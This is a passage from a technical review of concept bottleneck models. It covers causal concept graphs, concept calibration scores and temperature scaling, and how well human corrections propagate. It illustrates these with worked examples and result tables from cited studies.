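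The weights in this simple-looking equation depend on the input, so they can differ from patient to patient. In an example from De Felice and colleagues, lung cancer has a probability of 0.99, yet a strong negative weight on "cancer or tuberculosis" leads the model to predict no breathlessness. The arrow points the right way, but the weight has the opposite sign from what one would expect medically.

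De Felice and colleagues also tested the models on photographs of celebrities, using an invented, biased hiring rule. Under this rule, attractive people count as "qualified", and qualified people with a pointy nose "should be hired". They fixed "qualified" and measured how much changing "attractive" still affected the hiring prediction. The effect was exactly zero in C²BM, 14.8% in the SCBM, and between 11.8% and 21.9% in two standard CBMs.

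This follows from C²BM's graph, which has no other path from "attractive" to the hiring decision. The model may still be unfair, because the weights for the hiring prediction come from the photograph, so the encoder could respond to the person's attractiveness without using the concept.

### Where the graph comes from, and what happens if it is wrong

Data alone usually cannot determine a causal graph. If two concepts are correlated and nothing else is known, an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well. C²BM's search algorithm starts with no arrows, adds the links that improve the fit most, then removes those whose removal helps. It leaves a link undirected if the data do not determine its direction. A language model then uses retrieved documents to choose whether each undirected link should point one way, point the other way or disappear. It does this ten times per link, and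 C²BM uses the most frequent answer.

De Felice and colleagues checked the method on simulated data from five published networks:

| Network | Arrows in the true graph | Errors from data alone | Errors after the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (proteins in cells) | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance (car insurance) | 52 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 13 | 10 |
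| Hailfinder (storms) | 66 | 22 | 22 |

The language model helped most on Sachs, but the documents it was given there seem to have included the paper that published the network. Without documents, 12 errors remained. On Asia, the language model alone made 13 errors. The results also depend on plenty of data, since cutting the sample from 10,000 cases to 100 raised the errors on Asia from 1 to 6. Photographs of faces or birds have no agreed true graph to check against.

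In the coloured-digit test, the data-driven search found a spurious correlation between colour and oddness, which the language model removed using knowledge from outside the data.

To test the effect of a wrong graph, De Felice and colleagues reversed, added or removed between 5% and 100% of the arrows and retrained the model. Label accuracy hardly changed, which they present as robustness. On Asia it fell from 71.8% with the smallest corruption to 70.2% with the largest, and on Insurance it was 67.2% both times.

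C²BM can provably approximate any prediction whatever its graph, because its weights can carry information from the input that bypasses the arrows. Good label accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the graph is right. The test did not measure accuracy after corrections, where the arrows matter most. A missing arrow would stop a correction from reaching an effect, and a reversed one would send it to the cause instead. An extra arrow could spread it along a spurious correlation, which is the fault the C²BM paper finds in covariance models. The paper's measure of graph quality penalises an extra arrow four times as heavily as a missing one.

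In TRACE, the graph comes from the clinical criteria, so its arrows are not in doubt. But applying the criteria's thresholds to the true measurements gave a macro F1 of 0.35, worse than TRACE's 0.48, probably because doctors also consider factors such as steroid use and the patient's general condition. On the test split where TRACE did best, out of five, replacing the expert graph with a flat list of concepts lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.35. Keeping the graph but letting the network learn the percentages and flags, instead of calculating them with the exact formulas, gave 0.32, so the arrows were useful only together with those formulas.

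### Other concept graphs

Kalampalikis and colleagues compare the models by writing each as a matrix of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row i and column j if concept i may influence concept j:

| Model | Pattern of ones |
|---|---|
| Standard CBM | Only the diagonal |
| Autoregressive CBM | Everything above the diagonal as well |
| SCBM | The same above and below the diagonal |
| C²BM | Only some entries above the diagonal |

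Apart from the diagonal, C²BM has the same pattern as an autoregressive CBM with most of the links removed. De Felice and colleagues did not include an autoregressive model in their comparison. Including one would have helped show how much of C²BM's advantage comes from having the right arrows and how much from predicting concepts in sequence.

Causal Concept Graph Models, which Dominici and colleagues introduced in 2025, can learn their graph during training. According to Kalampalikis and colleagues, these models learn relations between the concepts and copies of those concepts, represent concepts as vectors, and require considerably more computation. De Felice and colleagues count these models as associational too. They distinguish between a model whose internal causal structure a user can understand and one whose structure matches the world. For example, a model can be transparent about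 using colour to decide whether a digit is odd, even though colour does not make a digit odd.

*Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* makes no causal claim. It learns one table A of link strengths between concepts, shared by all images, and each concept takes in the activations of its neighbours:

new activations = σ( D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) × old activations )

Here σ is a nonlinear function, I adds a link from each concept to itself, and D contains each concept's total link strength, which keeps the activations of well-connected concepts from growing too large. The model repeats this step three times, with a separate table each time. If two concepts have a link of strength 1 and activations of 0.9 and 0.1, both activations become 0.5 before the model applies σ. Raising the second activation to 1 would make both 0.95.

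Training rewards correct labels and penalises the total strength of the links, and it requires no labels for the relations. It also uses a contrastive loss, which makes the activations for an image more similar to that image's features than to those of other images. The links represent whatever helped with these objectives. They improved classification and corrections by about 1% to 2% on average across eight datasets, but the update is a learned form of averaging, so it gives neither the conditional probability nor the effect of a causal intervention.

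### Exact inference in a causal circuit

The Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuit (CNPC), which Chen and Zhao introduced in March 2026, computes causal effects exactly, given a graph. It turns the graph into a circuit of additions and multiplications. For cancer and cough, the circuit computes

f = Σ p(cancer) × p(cough | cancer) × λ(cancer) × λ(cough),

where the sum covers all four combinations of present and absent. Each λ is a switch that is 1 for values that are still possible and 0 for the others.

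To condition on a cough, the model sets the terms for "no cough" to zero. The remaining terms are 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 with cancer and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 without it, so the probability of cancer is 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31, as before. To force a cough, the model also sets the probability of a cough to 1 both with and without cancer. The terms become 0.1 and 0.9, and the probability of cancer stays at 0.1.

With more variables, the circuit saves work by computing parts of the sum separately. If cancer also affects an X-ray, the circuit can sum over coughs and X-rays independently for each state of cancer. Query time is proportional to the circuit's size, which grows exponentially in the worst case.

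The circuit knows how the attributes are related but does not see the image. A neural network sees the image but predicts each attribute separately, so a correction does not affect its other predictions. CNPC combines the two after a correction:

p(attributes | x) ∝ network(attributes | x)^(1−α) × circuit(attributes)^α

Suppose that the network gives a yes-or-no attribute a probability of 0.3 and the circuit gives it 0.8. With α at 0.5, the combined probability is 0.57, and at 0.9 it is 0.76. The circuit's own calculation is exact, but this combination is an approximation. Chen and Zhao derive an exact formula for the case in which the attributes are the image's only causes:

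p(attributes | x, do) ∝ p(attributes | x) × circuit(attributes | do) / circuit(attributes)

They set it aside because images usually have other causes. It would have been a useful comparison on their digit data, where they choose the digits first and then pick images to match.

In those data, each image shows two digits and the label is their sum. The second digit is one higher than the first with probability 0.8 (a 9 is followed by a 0). On ordinary test images, CNPC was the most accurate model after any number of corrections. On three other datasets, all the models did about equally well.

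The differences were much larger on unfamiliar images. When Chen and Zhao turned the digit images upside down, the share of digits the models recognised fell from over 92% to below 20%. After one correction, CNPC's label accuracy was 23 percentage points higher than the next-best model's. On upside-down faces, it led by 24 points after two corrections.

These tests show that knowing how the attributes are related helps when the image is unreadable. They don't show that the relation has to be causal, because turning an image upside down leaves the 80% rule intact, and any model that had learned the rule could use it. On the upside-down images, accuracy kept rising as α approached 1, so ignoring the image altogether worked best. Chen and Zhao set α to 0.9 for all the unfamiliar images and chose it by validation for the ordinary ones, where 0.3 worked best in the cases they examined in detail.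 The other models had no comparable setting for reducing the image's influence. Chen and Zhao suggest using a detector of unusual inputs to set α for each image.

Another experiment paired each digit with a colour and reversed the pairing at test time. CNPC again did best after corrections. But colour was not one of the attributes, so this experiment does not test whether a correction spreads to a spuriously linked concept either.

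The graphs for two medical and biological datasets came from published networks, and the digits graph was known by design. Chen and Zhao drew the graph for the faces themselves, with arrows between attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". They assume that no hidden factor affects several attributes at once, which is doubtful for celebrity photographs because a red-carpet event could encourage both smiling and lipstick. They did not test CNPC with a wrong graph.

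Chen and Zhao treat every correction as a causal intervention, but the circuit could also condition on it just as exactly. The choice does not change the circuit's answer in their experiments because they always correct causes before effects. It would matter if a doctor corrected an effect, such as a cough, before its cause.

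## How well calibrated the concept probabilities are

When a doctor reports a cough, the model's updated probability of lung cancer depends on its earlier probability. If that earlier probability was 0.1 when it should have been 0.02, exact conditioning gives 0.31 instead of 0.08. So even a model that propagates corrections perfectly to other concepts needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that concepts given a probability of 0.1 are present 10% of the time.

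### The Brier score and the expected calibration error

Two scores are common. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the label c, which is 0 or 1:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

A perfect model scores 0, and one that always says 0.5 scores 0.25. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the n predictions into bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1. For each bin b, it compares the average stated probability e_b with the share o_b that has the concept:

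ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |o_b − e_b|

Suppose a model states three different probabilities of a yellow belly for 100 photographs:

| Stated probability | Photographs | With a yellow belly | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 24 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The gap is 0.1 for 80 of the 100 photographs, so the ECE is 0.08. The Brier score is 0.184. If all predictions in a bin are equal, as here, it splits into two parts:

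Brier = Σ_b (n_b/n)(o_b − e_b)² + Σ_b (n_b/n) o_b(1 − o_b)

The squared gaps contribute 0.008 to the Brier score, and the other 0.176 measures how poorly the model separates birds with yellow bellies from the rest. Changing the stated probabilities to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 would remove only the 0.008. A better Brier score can therefore come from better separation alone, and *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025) warns that the score on its own gives an incomplete picture of calibration.

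*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) notes that binned estimates of calibration error, such as the ECE, are biased. For example, if a bin holds 25 predictions of exactly 0.5 and the model is perfectly calibrated, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.08 between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. CUB's 5,794 test photographs give almost 650,000 concept predictions, so the bias hardly matters when the ECE is computed over all concepts together, but it can matter for a single rare concept.

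### What these scores miss

In the example, 46 of the 100 birds have a yellow belly. A model that predicted 0.46 for every photograph would have an ECE of 0, better than the model in the table. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a constant prediction equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated. But it can't help anyone decide which photograph to check, because every photograph gets the same probability. Its Brier score is worse than that of the model in the table, at 0.248 against 0.184.

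A small ECE can also hide large errors in the predictions that matter most. Suppose 95% of a model's concept probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and off by half a percentage point, while the other 5% are near 0.5 and off by 20 points. The ECE is then only 1.5%, even though the probabilities a user has reason to check are badly wrong. Pooling the concepts can hide more errors, since overconfidence about belly concepts can cancel underconfidence about wing concepts in the same bin.

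Neither the Brier score nor ECE tests dependence between concepts, because both look at one concept at a time. In the example of fur and scales, a model that treats the two as independent and one that treats them as mutually exclusive both get a Brier score of 0.25 and an ECE of 0. To tell the models apart, a test has to treat a combination of concepts as an event. For "fur and scales" together, the independent model has a gap of 0.25 between its predicted probability and the actual frequency. With 112 concepts, there are 6,216 pairs, which is feasible to check.

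### Five models on three datasets

The main comparison of concept calibration comes from Vandenhirtz and colleagues, who trained a hard CBM, a CEM, an autoregressive CBM and both versions of their SCBM ten times each. All five models used a pretrained ResNet-18 as the main network for CUB, a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a fully connected network for the synthetic data. Their concept accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each dataset, at about 62% on the synthetic data, 95% on CUB and 86% on CIFAR-10.

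Calibration differed much more. All values are percentages, and lower is better:

| Model | Synthetic, Brier | Synthetic, ECE | CUB, Brier | CUB, ECE | CIFAR-10, Brier | CIFAR-10, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 28.79 | 22.38 | 3.93 | 2.44 | 10.42 | 4.93 |
| CEM | 29.32 | 23.55 | 4.04 | 3.25 | 11.06 | 7.11 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 24.84 | 13.54 | 3.75 | 2.73 | 10.70 | 6.07 |
| Global SCBM | 27.73 | 20.10 | 3.87 | 2.33 | 9.95 | 2.88 |
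| Amortised SCBM | 25.58 | 15.57 | 3.64 | 1.85 | 9.84 | 2.22 |

The amortised SCBM was the best calibrated on both image datasets, and CEM had the highest ECE everywhere. But modelling dependence between concepts does not by itself ensure good calibration. The autoregressive CBM also models dependence, and its ECE was worse than the hard CBM's on CUB and CIFAR-10. Its Brier score on CUB was still better than the hard CBM's, so it probably separated present from absent concepts better there.

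The autoregressive model's lead on the synthetic data may simply come from how it was trained. Its concept predictor trained without the label loss and for only two thirds of the epochs, whereas the other models trained all their parts jointly for every epoch. The shorter training may matter because long training often makes networks overconfident.

The synthetic results are also poor in absolute terms. Vandenhirtz and colleagues generated these data by drawing logits from a normal distribution with mean zero and marking a concept as present if its logit was positive. Each concept is therefore present half of the time, and a model that always predicted 0.5 would have a Brier score of 25%. Only the autoregressive model did better, and only slightly. The hard CBM's scores are about those of a model that always predicts with 84% confidence and is right 61% of the time.

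The CUB results are far better than guessing. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) report that 20% of CUB's concept labels are positive, so always predicting 0.2 would give a Brier score of 16%. However, all photographs of a species share the same labels, so a model can be certain about a belly that is hidden in the photograph and still count as well calibrated. The original annotations describe individual photographs and cover the same 112 concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) uses both sets of labels to examine how CBMs reach their accuracy. Measuring calibration against the original annotations would tell us more about visible features, though the annotators' mistakes would affect the results.

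### Would a single temperature do as well?

Temperature scaling is the usual cheap remedy for poor calibration. It divides every logit by the same number T,

p = sigmoid(logit / T),

and chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. A T above 1 moves probabilities towards one half. With a T of 1.5, a logit of 3 gives 0.88 instead of 0.95.

The SCBM does something similar. Averaging over a normal distribution of logits with mean μ and variance v gives approximately

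p ≈ sigmoid( μ / √(1 + πv/8) ),

so a variance of 4 acts like a temperature of 1.6. The covariances do not appear in this formula. The probability of one concept depends only on its own mean and variance, and learning the covariances can improve its calibration only indirectly, by changing what the network learns. In a global SCBM, each concept has the same variance for every photograph, so its probabilities are practically those of a CBM with one fixed temperature per concept. The amortised version can vary the variance from photograph to photograph, which a fixed temperature cannot imitate.

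This makes a temperature-scaled CBM the natural baseline, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues did not include one. On the synthetic data, it could have changed the ranking. As T grows, all probabilities approach 0.5, where the Brier score is 25% and the ECE is close to 0. A hard CBM with the best T for the Brier score should therefore score about 25% or lower, which would be better than both SCBMs and almost as good as the autoregressive model. For CUB and CIFAR-10, the published numbers are not enough to tell whether the ranking would change.

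Results from other networks suggest that the baseline could be strong. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), fitting a single temperature cut the ECE of two networks that classify brain tumours on MRI scans, from 0.066 to 0.020 and from 0.072 to 0.016. Both networks had been underconfident, and the average temperature was 0.62.

The post-hoc SCBM leaves the original CBM unchanged, so it would be easy to use it to isolate the covariances' effect on calibration. One could compare the CBM's calibration with a single temperature, with learned variances only, and with the full covariance matrix. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that adding the covariance left concept accuracy at 94.9%, but they did not measure calibration.

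*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) points out that a single temperature never changes the order of the predictions, so it cannot improve the choice of which cases to send to a person first. A separate temperature for each concept could change that order. In a hard CBM, sampling from the rescaled probabilities would also change the zeros and ones that the label predictor receives, so it may be safer to show the rescaled probabilities to users and keep sampling from the original ones.

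Conformal methods are another option that requires little compute. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies them to a CBM's concept layer. They produce sets of plausible concepts but do not correct the probabilities.

### Doubt about concepts that are hard to see

Penaloza and colleagues proposed a different training loss, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), and examined whether models trained with it give uncertain predictions where they should. During training, a value for each concept is sampled from the model's prediction. If the value matches the label, there is no update for that concept. If it differs, the model gets the ordinary update towards the label. When the model gives the labelled value a probability of p, the average update towards it therefore shrinks from 1 − p to (1 − p)². At p = 0.9, this is a tenth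 of the usual update, so training does less to drive the probability all the way to 1.

The paper's examples show randomly chosen CUB test photographs with the concepts that had the highest uncertainty under each model. ProbCBM often assigned low uncertainty to concepts that were visually unclear. For one bird labelled as having grey legs, it gave that concept a probability of 0.00 and an uncertainty of only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard CBM gave a probability of 0.50 and the CPO model 0.62. This example somewhat favours the standard CBM, because the concept was selected for having the highest uncertainty under that model.

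The uncertainty scores also measure different things. For the standard CBM and CPO, the score is 4p(1 − p), which depends only on the probability. For ProbCBM, Penaloza and colleagues describe the score as the product of the embedding's variances, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, whereas Kim and colleagues had used the geometric mean. If all 16 variances halve, the geometric mean also halves, but the product falls to 1/65,536 of its original value. Using the raw product would make many concepts look almost certain. But the choice of score cannot explain the probability of 0.00 for the grey legs.

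In Penaloza and colleagues' occlusion test, uncertainty about correctly predicted concepts rose more consistently in the standard CBM and the CPO model than in ProbCBM, whose variance hardly changed. Kim and colleagues' earlier test had favoured ProbCBM. The results may differ partly because Penaloza and colleagues trained ProbCBM jointly, whereas Kim and colleagues trained it in two stages. The difference between CPO and the ordinary loss was modest overall, though CPO spread the increase over more concepts.

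These tests reward a model for becoming less sure, not for stating the right probability, and the study reports neither the ECE nor the Brier score. CPO's extra doubt may even make calibration worse. Suppose that 90% of the photographs that look a certain way have a concept. The ordinary loss is lowest at a probability of 0.9. With CPO's weaker updates, the pushes from the two kinds of label balance when

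0.9 × (1 − p)² = 0.1 × p²,

which gives p = 0.75. In general, the paper's gradient formula implies half the correct logit, the same as a temperature of 2. This could help a network that is overconfident to begin with, but so could temperature scaling.

Mukherjee and colleagues report rank correlations between the uncertainty in their credal intervals and errors. Rank correlations do not test calibration, because rescaling the uncertainty without changing its order leaves them unchanged. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez measured how much their five CBMs disagreed, but not whether averaging the models made the probabilities more accurate.

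### Wrong labels and corrupted scores

Random errors in the training labels damage calibration even if the model learns perfectly. If a share r of the labels is flipped, a concept with a true probability of q appears in the training data with a probability of

r + (1 − 2r)q.

With 40% of labels flipped, a concept that is plainly present gets a probability of 0.6 and one that is plainly absent gets 0.4. The order is still right, so a ranking measure such as AUC would not reveal the problem. Anyone who knows r can reverse the formula, and a temperature fitted on a few hundred clean labels would also help.

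Real networks also rank concepts less accurately when labels are noisy. Penaloza and colleagues swapped labels within groups of related concepts, for example by relabelling red wings as brown. When each group had a 40% chance of being altered, the concept AUC on CUB fell from 0.94 to 0.65 for the standard CBM and from 0.95 to 0.70 for the CPO model. The CPO model still identified 78% of the birds, two percentage points fewer than with clean labels. Its concept scores evidently still carried information about the species, but much of that information no longer matched the names of the concepts.

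In a more realistic test, they flipped labels more often where CUB's annotators were less sure, from 10% of the most confident answers to 40% of the least confident. The AUC fell to 0.88 for the standard CBM and 0.91 for the CPO model.

Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, corrupted the concept scores at test time instead, moving up to half of them to the wrong side of 0.5. Their label predictor stores one list of zeros and ones per class, called a prototype, and picks the class whose prototype is closest to the predicted scores. With the corrupted scores, it classified more images correctly than logistic regression on all three datasets, perhaps because no single concept has a large weight.

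They also used the distances to produce conformal sets of labels, which should contain the right label for 95% of images. The set is empty if every prototype is too far away. The reported accuracy of the sets must leave out the empty ones, because 95.0% accuracy and 53.3% empty sets could not otherwise both be true. Counting all images gives a different picture:

| Dataset | Label predictor | Empty sets | Right label in the other sets | Right label, all images |
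|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Logistic regression | 29.5% | 92.1% | 65% |
| CUB | Prototypes | 53.3% | 95.0% | 44% |
| RIVAL10 (everyday objects) | Logistic regression | 5.1% | 100.0% | 95% |
| RIVAL10 (everyday objects) | Prototypes | 5.4% | 99.9% | 95% |

The guarantee held on RIVAL10 and failed badly on CUB. It requires the calibration images to resemble the test images, and Zhang and colleagues mention that accuracy on CUB was much lower in testing than in training. If the concept predictor was trained on the calibration images, their distances would have been too small and the threshold too strict.

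### Few annotations and unfamiliar images

The largest reported improvement in concept calibration comes from a model that treats CUB's concepts as independent. VH-CBM, by Debole and colleagues, starts from the image embeddings of a pretrained model such as CLIP. People annotate the concepts in only 340 images. A Gaussian process then predicts each concept for a new image from the annotated images nearby. Two embeddings a and b count as similar to the degree

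K(a, b) = α² exp( −‖a − b‖² / 2ρ² ),

where α and ρ are fitted constants. If no annotated image is close, the prediction falls back towards a learned average and its variance grows.

Debole and colleagues measured calibration with the ECCE, a score that doesn't use bins. To compute it, they sorted the predictions by probability, kept a running total of the differences between labels and probabilities, and recorded how far the total moved from zero. The table compares VH-CBM, using CLIP, with a standard CBM trained on all the concept labels.

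| Dataset | ECCE, CBM | ECCE, VH-CBM | Concept AUC, CBM | Concept AUC, VH-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (rendered objects) | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| CelebA | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Derma (skin lesions) | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| CUB | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

VH-CBM ranked the concepts less well than the CBM, but its probabilities were far more accurate. Its AUC shows that it was not simply predicting the base rate for every input.

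The CBM's errors are suspiciously large. Positive and negative differences can cancel in the ECCE's running total but not in the ECE, so on the usual scale an ECCE of 0.32 implies an ECE of roughly that size or more. Vandenhirtz and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.024 for their hard CBM on the same dataset. An error of 0.38 on Shapes3D, where the CBM predicted the concepts almost perfectly, suggests that its scores were on the right side of the threshold but on the wrong scale. Temperature scaling could correct much of that, but the main comparison does not include it. VH-CBM was also better calibrated than simple linear classifiers on the same embeddings, which is stronger evidence that the Gaussian process itself helps.

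None of these calibration results covers images from a new source. Chen and Zhao's test on upside-down digits, for example, measured accuracy rather than calibration. Such shifts are routine for CBMs that learn concepts from a separate image collection. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that a concept can look different in that collection than in the images the model will classify.

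Evidence from other classifiers suggests that temperature scaling would not be enough. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images under simulated cloud. Under heavy cloud, one model's ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after, because the temperature had been fitted on clear images. Ensembles helped somewhat. A Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy, which makes VH-CBM a promising candidate for the same test. A hospital that changes its scanner would need concept labels for some of the new scans to check whether its fitted temperature still works.

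## Whether people need to correct fewer concepts

Users can use good concept probabilities to decide which concepts to check first. Researchers usually measure how much this helps with an intervention curve, which plots a model's accuracy against the number of corrected concepts. A program usually makes the corrections instead of a person. It replaces the predicted concepts with the dataset's labels, one by one or in groups, and measures the accuracy after each step.

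The horizontal axis counts every answer a user gives, whether or not it corrects a mistake. The hard CBM of Vandenhirtz and colleagues got 95.0% of the individual CUB concepts right, so it made between five and six errors among the 112 concepts of an average photograph. A user who checks 20 concepts at random will find one error on average. In a standard CBM, the other 19 answers have very little effect.

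### Three ways to need fewer answers

Suppose that a CBM misidentifies a yellow warbler because it has the colours of the breast, belly and crown wrong. The other 109 concepts are right. The number of answers needed to fix the species depends on how early the user checks the three colours, on whether one correction propagates to the other two, and on how strongly the label predictor responds to each correction. The table shows the average number of answers:

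| Model | Random order | Wrong concepts first |
|---|---|---|
| No propagation, and the label predictor needs all three colours | 85 | 3 |
| The first corrected colour fixes the other two | 28 | 1 |
| No propagation, but one correct colour is enough for the label predictor | 28 | 1 |

Concept accuracy is needed to tell the last two rows apart, because only propagation corrects colours that nobody has checked. The studies of SCBMs and ECBMs therefore plot both concept accuracy and species accuracy.

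A model can become more accurate without corrections while gaining less from them. Skirzyński and colleagues forced a CBM's label predictor to ignore whether a robot has knees, a concept the model could only guess. Accuracy without corrections rose, but the gain from correcting every concept shrank from about 8 percentage points to 1 or 2.

A curve can also be steep because it starts low. When the concept list for the robots was incomplete, correcting every concept raised the ECBM's accuracy from 74.0% to 84.3%. CEM gained less than 2 points but still ended higher, at 87.6%.

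### Checking the most uncertain concepts first

A random policy gives every unchecked concept the same chance of being next. An uncertainty-ordered policy starts with the most uncertain concept, which for most models is the one with a probability closest to 0.5. If the probabilities are 0.95 for a yellow breast, 0.55 for a yellow belly and 0.10 for a hooked beak, the user checks the belly first. This policy works badly if the model is confidently wrong, and it doesn't account for how much each concept affects the species prediction.

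Kim and colleagues used ProbCBM's variances instead of its probabilities to choose which concepts to correct first. They sorted the CUB concepts into 28 groups, such as all the wing colours, and corrected one whole group at a time, starting with the group that contained the most uncertain concept. Species accuracy rose faster than it did with five random orders, though it eventually reached 100% either way.

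This shows that the variances help ProbCBM's users decide what to correct first, but not that they need fewer corrections than users of another model, because the test compared two correction orders within one model. Some of the gain may also come from the size of the groups. A group with many colours is more likely to contain a very uncertain concept, and correcting that group settles more concepts at once.

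An uncertain concept is not always worth correcting in ProbCBM. In the robot experiments, Skirzyński and colleagues found that the "present" and "absent" anchors were nearly identical for a concept the model could not recognise. Replacing the concept's embedding with an anchor therefore removed any information the embedding held about the image and added almost nothing.

### The first few corrections

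Vandenhirtz and colleagues plotted intervention curves for the five models in their calibration comparison, correcting one concept at a time, starting with the most uncertain. On all three datasets, concept accuracy rose much faster in the SCBMs than in the other models. The SCBMs also gained the most label accuracy from a few corrections. The amortised version did better than the global one on photographs, but the global version was slightly ahead on the synthetic data, which came from a single fixed covariance matrix.

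The autoregressive CBM benefited more from corrections than the hard CBM, but it matched or overtook the SCBMs in label accuracy only when nearly all the concepts were correct. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute this to its independently trained label predictor, because a fully corrected list is the kind of input that predictor was trained on. Few people would correct nearly all the concepts in one photograph.

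Each model's own uncertainty estimates set the order of corrections, so these curves reflect both propagation and the quality of those estimates. The amortised SCBM was the best calibrated on both image datasets, so its mistakes may simply have been corrected sooner. A second test corrected concepts in random order, which removes this advantage. All the curves became flatter, but the SCBMs stayed ahead, which is good evidence that propagation itself helps. The effect is modest. In the later CUB experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues, species accuracy averaged about three points higher with an amortised SCBM than with a plain CBM over a long series of random corrections.

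On CIFAR-10, the first random corrections improved the SCBMs' concept accuracy without a matching improvement in label accuracy. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suspect that CLIP's concept annotations were too noisy.

In CUB, every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so the simulated user can report the colour of a belly that is out of view. This gives the model information about the species that nobody could get from the photograph. Eight yes-or-no answers could identify one of 200 species if each ruled out half of those remaining, though real concepts divide the species less evenly. Corrections should help less in photographs where the concepts vary within a species.

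### Better concepts without better labels

Propagating corrections to other concepts can improve concept predictions more than class predictions, as the ECBM results show. Xu and colleagues corrected increasing shares of the concepts on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA, in groups for CUB and individually for the other two. At every share, the ECBM had the highest accuracy on individual concepts and complete concept lists, but its class accuracy was lower than that of a standard CBM and CEM. The comparison with CEM followed the same pattern when the CUB concepts were corrected individually.

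Xu and colleagues explain that the other two models have strict bottlenecks, so correcting even a few concepts can considerably improve class predictions. They also note that CEM received corrections during training, while the ECBM did not, and that class accuracy was not their main aim.

The weights in the ECBM's search illustrate the first explanation. Corrected concepts can influence the species only through the global energy, which has a hundredth of the class energy's weight. Suppose the class energy is 2 lower for the wrong species than for the right one. Even if the user corrects all 112 concepts, the global energy must be more than 200 lower for the right species to change the prediction.

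The direct connection that makes the ECBM accurate without corrections also makes it harder to correct. A larger weight on the global energy would make the label more responsive, but when Xu and colleagues raised that weight to 1, the share of birds identified correctly without corrections fell from 81.2% to 75.6%.

### Cheaper rivals

A model can propagate corrections without a distribution over concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues mention a realignment module that learns to adjust a CBM's concept predictions, which Singhi and colleagues proposed in 2024, at about the same time as the SCBM. In principle, this is an ordinary prediction task in which the module receives the predicted concepts and a few simulated corrections, and learns to output the true values of the other concepts. It could also learn one-way implications, which a covariance cannot express. It would not necessarily give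 consistent probabilities for combinations of concepts, but a user who only wants to answer fewer questions may not need them.

The five-model comparison did not include a realignment module, so it shows that propagation helps but not that propagation requires a Gaussian distribution. The post-hoc SCBM is the natural model to compare with realignment because both add propagation to an existing CBM.

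Another option is to simulate corrections during training. CEM does this with RandInt, which randomly replaces some predicted concepts with their true values. This teaches the label predictor to respond to corrections, but correcting one concept still doesn't change the others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later developed a version of CEM that, as Vandenhirtz and colleagues note, also learns which concept to ask about.

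The two main comparisons treated rehearsal differently. Xu and colleagues used CEM with RandInt, and it beat the ECBM on class accuracy after corrections. Vandenhirtz and colleagues left rehearsal out so that no model had an advantage from special training, and CEM then responded poorly to corrections. Leaving it out is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the architecture, but neither comparison shows whether an SCBM beats a CEM trained as its designers intended, which matters to someone choosing a model. Because the experiments also differ in other ways, they don't show how much RandInt improved CEM.

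### When people are unsure

All the curves so far assume the person always knows the answer. Collins and colleagues let people express doubt. If someone puts the probability of a yellow belly at 0.7, a CBM uses 0.7 as the concept's value, and a CEM mixes its "present" and "absent" vectors in a ratio of 70 to 30.

The first simulations of uncertain answers used chest X-rays and images of handwritten digits that the model had to add up. Even a little uncertainty sharply reduced the benefit of corrections for both CBMs and CEMs trained on labels without uncertainty. One likely reason is that the user's answer replaces the model's prediction instead of being combined with it. If a concept is present and the model gives it a probability of 0.95, replacing that with a user's cautious 0.7 makes the concept's value less accurate.

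Training on uncertain concept labels made the models more robust, even when the uncertainty in training differed from the uncertainty at test time. Too much uncertainty in training made them worse.

Another difficulty is that the original CUB annotations include remarks such as "Probably", which someone has to turn into numbers. Collins and colleagues found that the choice of numbers could change the results dramatically. They also found that corrections were much less useful when the doubt was spread over every bill shape. A person may hesitate between a dagger-shaped and a pointed bill but be certain that it isn't rounded.

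For CUB-S, 89 people gave probabilities for all 28 concept groups in two photographs each, or 4,984 groups in total. Several CBMs and CEMs had misclassified about half of the photographs. On average, people's probabilities were too low for unlikely concepts and too high for likely ones. Some of this apparent error comes from the reference answers, which were averages for the species, so reasonable doubt about a hidden part could be counted as error.

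CEMs had trouble with these real answers. Collins and colleagues tried a random policy and one called Skyline, which approximates the best possible order using knowledge unavailable in practice. Even Skyline achieved only part of the possible improvement, and some answers changed a correct species prediction to a wrong one. Training on uncertain labels recovered part of the loss.

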